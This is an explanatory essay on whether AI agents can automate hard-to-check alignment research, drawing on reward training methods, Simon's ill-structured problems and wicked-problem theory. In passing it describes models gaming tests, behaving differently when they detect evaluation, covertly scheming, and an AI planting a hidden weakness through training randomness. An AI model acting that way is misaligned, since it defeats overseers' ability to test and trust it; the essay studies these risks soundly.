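# Can AI automate alignment research that cannot be precisely specified?

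## What would be automated, and how models learn from checkable tasks

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to find out whether they do. Most of it today concerns large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Companies then train these models further to answer questions, write software and work through long assignments as agents. The models can pick up unwanted habits, such as flattering users, inventing facts, or cheating at a task and reporting success. Researchers study how these habits arise and how to train them away. They also have to check whether the training worked, which is often harder.

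Since 2022, some alignment researchers have planned to hand much of their work to AI models. Whether they can depends on how current models improve. Progress has been fastest where a program can check the result, such as a proof, a piece of code, or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule). Some alignment research can be checked this way, but much of it can't, and experts disagree about what would count as doing it well.

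### Four tasks

The most routine task is tuning a training method against a benchmark. A researcher picks a failure, say deception, that already has a public benchmark such as MASK. The researcher thinks of a way to train the model out of it, runs the training, checks the score and tries again. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents run this loop on ten failures, including sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

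Before MASK could be used, people had to design it. Designing a test of honesty means deciding what counts as a lie, inventing situations that might prompt one, and interpreting the results correctly. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a training dataset that had made the model much better at telling tests from real use. When they removed the dataset, the model became less alert to tests and less misaligned. If a test designer had missed this, the model's score would have looked sound but might have shown only how the model behaves when tested.

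Then someone must judge whether all the evidence together shows that a new model is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The evidence might include hundreds of behavioral experiments and some measurements of the model's internal workings. Nobody can check the estimate by putting the model where it could do serious harm and waiting to see whether it does.

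The last task is choosing which research to pursue next. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, told Filan that alignment was still "so vague and confusing" that experts disagreed widely about the most promising directions.

### The plan to automate the work

The plan became OpenAI policy in August 2022, when *Our approach to alignment research* named three pillars: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. The third relied on OpenAI's view that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, so human researchers could move from writing research to reviewing what AI systems write. That year, Leike called the goal a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*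 (2025) adopts the term for AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up the automated researcher's work. The final goal was to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI gave itself four years and set aside 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Researchers now use the term automated alignment researcher for any AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction.

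Carlsmith argues for building a trustworthy AI researcher first because this is no harder than building a trustworthy superintelligence directly. If people can build the superintelligence without AI help, they can also build the researcher. They might be able to build the researcher even if they can't build the superintelligence on their own.

Filan objected that a good automated researcher would have to be creative, able to plan, and expert in how AI goes wrong, and asked what would be left for it to solve if people could already make such a system safe. Leike answered that the order in which these skills appear is an empirical question, and that much of the work consists of small tasks that require no long-term goals, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper. Filan replied that even this small task requires the big picture. Leike agreed, and proposed describing the big picture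 in the model's instructions and having a person rate whether the suggested direction looks better than their own ideas. This may work, but it makes human approval the training signal for a task on which, by Leike's own account, experts disagree.

The case for hurrying is that if AI systems begin to do most of the work of making AI more capable while the work of making it safe still depends on people, whom Carlsmith describes as slow and scarce, those people will probably run out of time. Leike told Filan that recruiting AI is quicker than recruiting people because it takes only more chips. He wanted around 99 or 99.9% of tasks automated. If people need to do only one hundredth of the work, the same staff can support about a hundred times as much. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the same reason for automating, that safety research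 must keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

The argument holds only if capabilities research accelerates and governments and companies do not slow it down to let human researchers catch up. Carlsmith would welcome a slowdown but doubts that a long one is achievable.

Part of the plan has already happened. By January 2026, according to Leike, Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. It had also passed the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming. Yet Leike called automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and wrote that his team had made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. He did not think this ruled out the plan, partly because decisions that call for research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's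 time. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance. A team can choose a test in an afternoon and then waste a year improving scores on it if the test is bad.

### Training with verifiable rewards

Models might be strong at the engineering and weaker at the taste because of how they learn from automatic checks. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the known one, code passes a test or a proof is valid.

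Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes eight attempts at it, which differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Suppose two of the eight match. The average reward is then 2/8 = 0.25, and the training algorithm subtracts this average from each attempt's reward:

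- correct attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The result, the reward minus the group's mean, is the attempt's "advantage", which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as R − μ. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the words of the two correct attempts more probable, with a weight of 0.75, and the words of the six wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.25. A further term penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. Training then moves on to the next problem.

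The advantages in a group always add up to zero (here 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0), so each attempt counts only relative to the others in its group. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the check. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

Many systems also rescale the advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example this is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into roughly +1.73 and −0.58. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its scaled advantage would have been about +2.65, so the division amplifies rare successes. It can also make training unstable on very hard or very easy problems, so a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. As *GRPO,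 Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out, the methods all subtract the mean and differ only in how they handle the spread.

In the largest model Lambert and colleagues trained, the stage with verifiable rewards raised the score on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, from 59.9 to 67.3.

The signal is coarse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard version gives every word in an attempt the same credit. A muddled step in a solution that happens to come out right is therefore reinforced along with the good steps. Near misses also get no partial credit, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so a proof with a single typo earns the same reward as a made-up one. Developers can make up for this coarseness by running the check millions of times, since it is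 automatic and takes little compute.

### When there is nothing to check against

No program can compute whether a summary is helpful or an explanation is clear. For work like this, developers usually ask people which of two outputs is better, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Its score serves as the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes how verifiable rewards remove the need for both the comparisons and the second model. The arithmetic of the eight attempts can stay the same with either kind of reward, but a high reward means something different. A matching answer is right whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas a high score from a reward model means that the raters would probably have liked the output.

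This is often good enough. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, which it trained this way with about 20,000 hours of human feedback, to those of a model a hundred times larger. But the method's basic limitation, according to OpenAI, is that it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the model does. On tasks where they cannot, a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

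Models can also game automatic checks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* claims that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". This is nearly right for proof checkers but too strong for software, since a program can compile, pass every test its developers wrote, and still be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recognizes this gap, and models have exploited it in practice. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to "hacking test cases". Reward hacking is the general name for raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

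The more serious limit is scope. The guide lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games as checkable domains. It does not list choosing a research direction, and it is hard to see how anyone could check such a choice.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this difference as one between crisp and fuzzy tasks, terms they credit to Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

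A model can learn a fuzzy task, one that nobody can specify precisely, if people can judge the results reliably. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but people can say whether a photograph contains one, and their answers make excellent training data. Bowkis and colleagues say current models write well for the same reason, because people judge writing reliably enough to train on. Human judgement is a worse guide on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where it is *systematically* flawed. Random errors by raters tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a model that learns from systematic errors learns the flaw too, so on these tasks raters' approval does not show that the work is correct.

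Of the four tasks, tuning a method against a benchmark is crisp if the only question is whether the score rose, but fuzzy if the question is whether the model became more honest. Writing the code for an honesty test is crisp, but designing the test as a whole is fuzzy, because a badly conceived test runs as smoothly as a good one and nobody has an independent measure of honesty to check it against. Bowkis and colleagues count both judging whether a new model is safe and steering a body of research as hard to supervise. They also warn against treating the boundaries as clean. An agent that searches for bad behavior in a model seems to have a well-defined job, but it has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and those small decisions affect the large ones.

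Leike starts from the same distinction but is more hopeful. He argues that researchers have already turned several fuzzy questions into measurable ones. Anthropic, for example, uses automated audits to estimate how aligned its models are. In these audits, one model tries to provoke misconduct in another, and a third grades the transcript. He calls this measure "very imperfect" but the best available. The disagreement is therefore more about how many fuzzy tasks people can make crisp without losing what mattered in them than about which tasks are fuzzy today.

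Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field by purpose instead. Empirical research designs and runs experiments, given some notion of what to aim for. Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular systems more aligned, for example by auditing the data that will train them; he calls it engineering, where empirical research is science. (Carlsmith has a related division, into pushing up a number, normal science and conceptual research, which goes by how people evaluate the work.)

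Cotton-Barratt counts the design of benchmarks and other metrics as conceptual research. This is surprising because the people who run the experiments usually design the metrics too, and he grants that the two are tightly intertwined. But he classifies research by what AI will be able to take over, and it is easy to imagine agents that run every experiment and improve every score while people still have to design the metrics. Empirical research needs nearly the same skills as research on AI capabilities, so he expects its automation to arrive without special effort. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal of progress. On this view, tuning against a benchmark could be automated years before designing the honesty test, even though they look like neighboring steps of one project.

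He adds that the order matters because researchers might be better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. If so, optimizing for the best available metric could produce worse systems than following their best judgement about how to train.

The question, then, is whether what models learn from checkable tasks generalizes to designing the honesty test, judging the safety evidence and choosing the research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task without being able to grade performance on it. So the evidence is mostly indirect. Studies of ill-structured problems, whose goal or test of success is not fully given at the start, and arguments about checking help indicate whether to expect any generalization. Training experiments can measure it, but only on open-ended tasks that someone has found a way to grade. Trials on alignment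 problems that have a score show what agents do with a target people have supplied, and records of open-ended work show what they do without one. Attempts to score research quality and experiments on how people judge research help indicate how far to trust the grades.

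## Arguments from the study of ill-structured and wicked problems

Psychologists and planners studied problems without a clear test of success long before anyone trained a language model. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called a problem well-defined if there is a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. He did not define an ill-defined problem, and others took up the question. Some asked whether a computer could solve such problems, while others tried to explain why experts kept failing at them.

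### The composer and the weak methods

Walter Reitman, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, studied an extreme case of an ill-structured problem: writing a fugue, a piece of music built from overlapping imitations of one melody. The historical talk *On fugues and functionalism* (2020) recounts that around 1960 he and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing one, which produced a 150-page transcript. Reitman wanted to see whether the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program by Allen Newell, J.C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, could reproduce what the composer did. GPS compares the current state of a problem with the goal and looks for a move that reduces the difference. Someone must therefore give it a set of moves and either a description of the goal or a test for it.

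The composer started with one main requirement, that the result be a fugue, which Reitman called an "open constraint" because it is incompletely specified. Further requirements emerged during the work. The composer tried a counter-melody and dropped it because it repeated the theme, an objection that could not have arisen before there was a theme. The composer also wanted the piece to suit the piano, though nobody had asked for that. Reitman called this growth in requirements "constraint proliferation". He found that early versions of GPS could not accommodate important parts of the composer's behavior, and he built a different program, Argus, which could drop one line of work when an idea about another came up.

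Designing an honesty test is similar. The researcher starts with an open constraint, that the test must measure honesty, and may learn only from reading the transcripts that the scenarios must also not look like a test.

In 1969, Newell characterized ill-structured problems as those for which only "weak" methods are available. A weak method works on many problems because it uses little knowledge about any of them, and it is slow for the same reason. The most basic is generate and test, which proposes candidates and checks each one. In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich explain the trade-off between generality and power with a simple equation. To solve one like x + 3 = 10, a naive program tries whole numbers until one fits. A better program subtracts 3 from 10 and proposes only 7. The second program is faster because knowledge has moved from the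 test into the part that proposes answers. It is also less flexible, since the naive program could solve a different equation if someone changed only the test.

Training on verifiable rewards has a similar effect. After enough training, the model's first answers usually pass the check, so knowledge that was in the check is now in the model. Bennett and Dietterich analyzed simple procedures, not trained networks, so experiments are needed to find out whether a language model also becomes less flexible.

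Even Newell's weak methods need some kind of test, though. Generate and test needs one that recognizes a solution. Hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing something and keeping the changes that help, needs only a comparison between two candidates. Tuning a training method against a benchmark is hill-climbing. For choosing a research direction, the only available comparison is somebody's opinion. Unless that opinion is good, the task lacks the test that even weak methods require.

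### Simon's criteria

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, complained that "ill structured" was a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object", which tells us only what a thing is not. To give it some content, he listed six features and counted a problem as well structured to the extent that it has them:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
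2. A "problem space", a representation of the possible states of the problem, can hold the starting point, the goal and every state that the solver might consider on the way.
3. The space can represent the permitted moves, and also moves that the solver might consider without knowing whether they are permitted.
4. It can represent any knowledge that the solver might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
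6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Few problems meet all the criteria. Proving a theorem in formal logic fails the fourth, even though a program can check the proof, because a mathematician who is stuck may borrow an idea from another proof or step outside the formal language, and nobody can list such resources in advance. In chess, the best move is well defined in principle, but no program can search every line of play to the end. It has to estimate how good a position is, and the move with the highest estimate may still lose the game.

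Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and depends on the solver's computing power and patience, which determine what is "practicable". He thought it was hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalized. The table applies his criteria to the four alignment tasks.

| Simon's criterion | Tuning a method against a benchmark | Designing an honesty test | Judging whether a model is safe | Choosing the next research |
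|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanical test of a solution | Yes: a program computes the score | No: there is no independent measure of honesty | No: nothing reveals the correct probability of scheming | No: experts disagree about what is promising |
| 2. Space of all states | Partly: it covers settings, but not methods nobody has invented | No: nobody can list every kind of lie | Partly: the answer is a number, but the possible explanations are open | No: the best direction may be one nobody has thought of |
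| 3. Space of all moves | Mostly: rules can fix the data and computing power allowed | No: the designer may borrow from any field | No: any new experiment or argument may count | No: a team may redefine what it is looking for |
| 4. Room for all new knowledge | Partly: scores fit, but an insight into why the model lies may not | No: learning that models recognize tests changes the task | No: a new form of deception changes what old evidence means | No: a result elsewhere can open a new field |
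| 5. Accurate prediction of effects | No: only a training run shows what a change does | No: models may act differently in use | No: the evidence comes from tests, the risk from use | No: experiments produce surprises |
| 6. Practicable computation | Mostly: runs on small models are cheap | Partly: running a test is cheap, but covering every situation is not | No: nobody can search every situation the model will meet | No: trying every direction would take too long |

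Tuning does best, though its "yes" in the first row holds only if the goal is a higher score.

That row seems to matter more than the others. Computers have become far better than people at chess, and AI systems now find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find. Neither activity meets all of Simon's criteria, but both end in a clear verdict, when one player wins or a program accepts the proof. The missing structure did not stop AI in these cases, where it had a verdict to learn from, but the other three tasks have no such verdict.

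Lynch, Ashley and colleagues (2010), in *Intelligent Tutoring Technologies for Ill-Defined Problems and Ill-Defined Domains*, discuss the puzzle of whether dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares can cover a checkerboard with two opposite corners removed. They cannot, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same color. Finding this argument takes ingenuity, but once someone has found it, the answer is beyond dispute. By contrast, someone asked for the best way to teach the puzzle must decide what "best" means and for which students, and others can reasonably reject that decision along with the answer. Lynch and colleagues argue that reframing a problem to reach a verifiable answer differs in kind from reframing it to reach one that people can only defend. If they are right, success in mathematics, even highly creative mathematics, is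 weaker evidence about research taste than it seems. But this difference does not show that a model must learn the two tasks separately, since people who are good at one are sometimes good at the other.

### How the architect copes

Simon thought that people solve ill-structured problems one piece at a time. His example is an architect designing a house. The client has some wishes and a budget, which Simon expects the architect to raise. There is no definite test for a good design, and no complete list of materials the architect could use.

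An architect asked to design a house recalls a list of things to settle, such as the floor plan and the structure. Working on the structure leads to the utilities, and then to the heating. Suppose the house must stay at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, a difference of 75 degrees. If the walls lose *k* units of heat per hour for every square foot and every degree of difference, the heating must supply 75 × *k* × (area of the walls) units an hour. The architect has gone from a vague request to a specific calculation. Simon calls such a problem well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large".

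The work alternates between two processes. One solves the current subproblem, and the other changes the problem by retrieving new requirements and alternatives from memory in response to features of the design so far. Simon argued that this required no new kind of mechanism, and that the main thing AI programs had lacked was a very large memory of things that might become relevant.

This is a fairly direct argument for automating fuzzy research, and part of it still looks right. Language models have the large memory it calls for, and an agent that turns "find out whether this model is honest" into writing scenarios, running them and grading transcripts works much as the architect does. However, Simon's confidence in the mechanisms of 1973 looks misplaced. GPS-style programs never learned to design houses, and the systems that now handle open-ended requests gained that ability by training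 on enormous amounts of text. Reed, in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, supports Simon's view that one framework can cover both kinds of problem, but adds that its principles apply differently as problems become more ill structured.

On Simon's account, a solver who knows more will find more structure in a problem only if it can also consider more at once. Knowledge lets the architect recognize heating as a problem with a formula, but it also adds to the things that might matter, and Simon traces ill-structuredness to the gap between what a solver has stored and the little it can use at any one moment. Current models can take in a long document at once, which suggests that some research tasks should be less ill structured for them than for people. This does not give them the missing test, because a solver could consider everything relevant to whether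 a model is scheming and still have nothing to compare its answer with.

Simon notes a drawback of dividing the problem, which is that people working on one part tend to neglect its connections with the others. A later decision may undo an earlier one after the architect has forgotten why the earlier one was made. The finished house can then satisfy every requirement the architect remembers at the final check but violate one that the design had met months before. Some requirements never come to mind. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who draws the facade before the floor plan will end up with a different house.

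Large organizations try to catch these losses. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's account, by then about fifty years old, of how the British navy designed a battleship. The specialists in guns, engines, torpedoes and signalling each had a fairly well-structured job. When their plans came together, their requirements usually overlapped, and the ship could not meet them all within its limits. Round-table conferences settled the compromises, and about fourteen departments had a say in the final arrangements.

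An overall safety assessment is similar. Suppose one team reports that a model told no lies in its tests, and another reports no sign of a hidden objective in the model's internals. Both may have done their part well. Someone still has to notice that both teams used scenarios the model could recognize as tests, even though nobody was assigned to check for this. AI agents could also hold the round-table conference, but it would catch the problem only if at least one of them thought to raise it.

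### Wicked problems

Also in 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, published *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They wanted to explain why professional planners, with all their technical skill, had so much trouble with social problems. Their answer was that planners had borrowed their methods from people who work on "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. Problems like poverty and street crime are "wicked", and Rittel and Webber gave such problems ten properties:

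1. *There is no definitive formulation.* What one needs to know about poverty depends on what one might do about it, so nobody can finish describing the problem before starting to solve it.
2. *There is no stopping rule.* Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience.
3. *Solutions are good or bad, not true or false.* People judge them by their own interests and values.
4. *There is no immediate or ultimate test.* Consequences keep spreading, and later ones may outweigh the early benefits.
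5. *Every solution is a one-shot operation.* A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily take it back.
6. *There is no complete list of solutions or permitted operations.* Someone can always propose another way to reduce crime, and whether to allow it is a matter of judgement.
7. *Every wicked problem is essentially unique.* A city that copies another's subway may find that one overlooked difference outweighs all the similarities.
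8. *Every wicked problem is a symptom of another.* Street crime may stem from poverty, and treating the symptom may make the underlying problem harder to treat.
9. *The choice of explanation determines the solution.* Someone who blames crime on too few police will want a different remedy from someone who blames too many guns.
10. *The planner has no right to be wrong.* Scientists may propose hypotheses that fail, but planners are responsible for what their actions do to people.

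The alignment tasks have these properties to very different degrees.

| Rittel and Webber's property | Tuning a method against a benchmark | Designing an honesty test | Judging whether a model is safe | Choosing the next research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | No: "raise this score" is complete | Yes: what counts as a lie is part of the task | Partly: scheming has a definition, but borderline cases remain | Yes: experts disagree about what alignment requires |
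| 2. No stopping rule | No: a team can set a target score | Yes: there is always another situation to try | Yes: more evidence is always possible | Yes: each result raises new questions |
| 3. Good or bad, not true or false | No: the score rose or it did not | Yes: tests are better or worse | Mostly no: the model is scheming or it is not | Yes: directions are more or less worthwhile |
| 4. No immediate or ultimate test | No: the score arrives after each run | Yes: only other imperfect measures can check it | Yes: good conduct so far also fits a patient schemer | Mostly: results arrive late, and those of neglected directions never do |
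| 5. One-shot operation | No: a team can repeat the run | Mostly no: designers can revise a draft | Yes, if people act on it: a release may do lasting harm | Partly: a team can change course but not recover the time |
| 6. No complete list of solutions | Yes, unless the team varies only fixed settings | Yes: any scenario might work | Partly: the estimates have a range, the arguments do not | Yes: new directions keep appearing |
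| 7. Essentially unique | No: the same loop works on many failures | Partly: newer models may recognize old designs | Partly: each model may differ in a way that matters | Mostly: the state of the field never recurs |
| 8. Symptom of another problem | Yes: the failure may come from earlier training | Yes: people need tests because they cannot read a model's aims | Yes: for the same reason | Yes: disagreement about directions reflects disagreement about risks |
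| 9. Explanation determines solution | Partly: a theory suggests methods, but the score decides | Yes: if models lie to please, the test needs users with opinions | Yes: a clean record may mean honesty or an alert model | Yes: each theory of the danger favors its own program |
| 10. No right to be wrong | No: a failed run wastes only time and computing power | Partly: errors matter once others rely on the test | Yes: other people bear the harm | Partly: failed research is normal, but time may be short |

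### Is wickedness a category?

Rittel and Webber did not say how many of the properties a problem needs before it counts as wicked, which matters here because many of the entries are "partly". In *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017), John Alford and Brian Head criticize writers who treat all wicked problems as equally intractable. They argue that problems vary in complexity and in how much the people involved disagree, and that the response should vary accordingly. This fits the alignment tasks well. Designing an honesty test and judging a model's safety might both count as wicked, but a manager could not decide how to handle either from that label alone.

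Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe go further in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2019) and reject the concept of wicked problems on philosophical and practical grounds. They argue that public problems vary in how difficult they are to structure, partly because of the political distance between the people concerned, and that wicked problems are not a separate class. They also argue that the contrast with tame problems relies on too simple a picture of how natural scientists work.

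Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker argue in *Design, science and wicked problems* (2013) that wicked problems do not distinguish design from science. They trace wickedness to three sources: solvers have limited resources, the systems they deal with are complex, and the problems involve values. Scientists face all three, and they too must decide what is worth explaining, reformulate their questions as they go, and stop before the evidence is complete.

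If this is right, calling alignment research wicked barely distinguishes it from other research. An AI that can do ordinary science well already copes with much of what Rittel and Webber described. I doubt the critics' point removes every difference, though. A developer that releases a scheming model may not be able to undo the result, whereas a chemist can usually repeat a failed experiment.

### An unclear goal and the lack of a harmless trial

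The ten properties mix an unclear goal with the lack of a harmless way to test solutions, but these difficulties can occur separately. The composer didn't have a clear goal but could try any number of phrases at the piano and discard them without harm. Someone defusing a bomb knows exactly what the goal is but can't safely test a guess.

Designing an honesty test is closer to the fugue, because nobody can say exactly what the finished test should be, but researchers can run a draft, read the transcripts and revise it. Judging whether a model is safe is closer to the bomb. Whether the model is scheming is a reasonably clear question, but nobody can safely test the answer directly. Choosing which research to pursue has an unclear goal, and its trials are harmless but slow.

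The remedies also differ. When the goal is unclear, trials help, because people often learn what they want by seeing what they do not want. They can also impose a clear goal with a formula or a rubric (a written list of grading criteria), but this may only hide the difficulty. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* gives an example about drinking water in which a formula hides disagreement among stakeholders. When no harmless trial exists, agreeing on the goal does not help much. Researchers need a safe substitute, such as a smaller model or a simulated setting, and a reason to believe that what they learn from it will hold in the real case.

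### From "wicked" to "cannot be automated"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes AI safety as a wicked problem in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). His subject is broader than alignment research because it includes the companies and societies that use AI. He concludes that safety has no single technical solution and that attempts to improve it can have unexpected side effects. This supports using several approaches and watching their results, but it is not an argument against giving some of the work to AI.

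Rittel and Webber objected to a procedure in which planners define the problem, then gather the facts and then compute the best solution. They recommended instead a process of argument in which the people involved gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution. A program that needs a complete specification before it starts cannot take part in such a process. A language model can propose a formulation and revise it in response to objections, though its revisions may not be good.

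Wickedness alone also does not show that alignment research cannot be automated, because the properties that make a problem wicked hinder human researchers too. People have no stopping rule for safety assessments and no independent measure of honesty. To show that AI cannot do the work, the argument needs a further premise about something that people have and AI cannot get.

If the planner has no right to be wrong, someone must answer for the decision, and it is hard to hold a model responsible the way we hold an official responsible. This need for accountability is a reason for a person to approve the safety assessment, and to understand it well enough to do so, but it does not require a person to do all the research behind it.

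A more serious argument concerns training, because wicked problems offer models no automatic check to learn from. Human researchers mostly lack one too. They learn from neighboring problems that do give feedback, from criticism and from working with more experienced people. The argument therefore holds only if models cannot carry over what they learn in these ways, or carry over much less of it than people do. Listing the properties of wicked problems cannot establish this claim about how models generalize.

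The fact that people do this work doesn't show that AI can do it, either. Rittel and Webber were writing about experts who handled wicked problems badly. An AI that matched human experts at judging whether a model is safe might repeat their mistakes on many more models before anyone noticed.

By analyzing a problem's structure, researchers can learn which test is missing and whether they could safely run it, but not how often a capable solver will succeed without it. People regularly design good houses and write good fugues, although both tasks fail most of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem, but they have had much less success in reducing street crime.

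## Arguments about when research can be checked

Leike's plan relies on research being much easier to check than to produce, a principle that Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, called "evaluation is easier than generation". He thinks it holds in most fields, including alignment research. If it does, people can let models produce a great deal of research and throw most of it away, so the plan doesn't need AI to handle ill-structured problems as well as the best people do.

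### Why checking might be easier

Leike's case that work is easier to check than to do comes partly from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking a finished Sudoku grid takes a minute, for example, while filling one in can take an hour. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. Leike also gives everyday examples. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Employers would have little reason to hire anyone if judging work took them as long as doing it.

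Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes about 12, split among four reviewers. In an experiment at the conference, separate committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, which Leike considers incredibly high for so little effort. Most submissions are rejected, though, so two committees would often agree by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, close to the conference's usual rate, they would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. The reviewers beat that by only about 15 percentage points. Two committees could also agree and both be wrong. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

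Leike (2023) also argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that at least some alignment research must be easier to check than to produce, because researchers persuade one another. If judging an alignment idea were as hard as inventing it, whoever had a good one could not convince anybody else, and everyone in the field would have to think of it separately. The argument doesn't show how much of the research is easier to check, or whether researchers are persuaded of the right things.

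Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Nutritional supplements are often poor because testing one takes laboratory equipment that buyers don't have. Checking also gets harder when the author wants to deceive the checker. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know of this trick would approve the code. If the code might be dangerous to run, the reviewer must judge it by reading alone, and Leike grants that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than checking it.

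### Flaws that the buyer does not notice

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that the principle holds in general. He points out that NP contains only problems that are easy to check, so checking is naturally the easier part there. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. It is easy, for example, to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

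A customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program, and can send back one that they can't tell will stop and ask for a simpler one. This works well for proofs and a lot of software. For an overall safety assessment, it works only if somebody can produce one simple enough to check, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Rejecting everything that can't be checked would be safe but might leave people with nothing to use.

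In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) attributes much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, to their different views on how easy it usually is to check work. Wentworth expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw he had never noticed and would have paid to fix. His example is a desk and screen that hold the neck at an awkward angle. The neck hurts only hours later, and it takes some thought to identify the cause. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to be in the same position as these buyers, since they don't fully understand what they want or what to look for.

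Several readers objected that this doesn't touch Leike's principle, which is a comparison. Wentworth can still tell that a chair is comfortable more easily than he can build one, and the flawed chair he buys is probably better than the one he would make. That seems right about chairs. But Wentworth's conclusion about AI needs much less than his claim about household goods. If people's survival depends on a system having some property, and they can't check that property, it doesn't help that they can check all the others. A chair that hurts your neck is still worth having. A safety assessment that gets everything right except whether the model is scheming is not. (Wentworth still gives a significant probability to AI doing most alignment work successfully, though he doesn't expect it to.)

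Training may add flaws of this kind. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the 2022 essay that gave Leike's goal its name, one critic objected that rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a related worry that people who can't do the research themselves will train their own bad ideas into the AI, which *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out." Leike accepts that any measure of research quality will fail if developers optimize for it hard enough, but replies that a flawed measure can be useful for a while. Nobody has worked out how long a measure of research quality would stay useful, or how people would know when it had stopped being useful.

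### Three kinds of research

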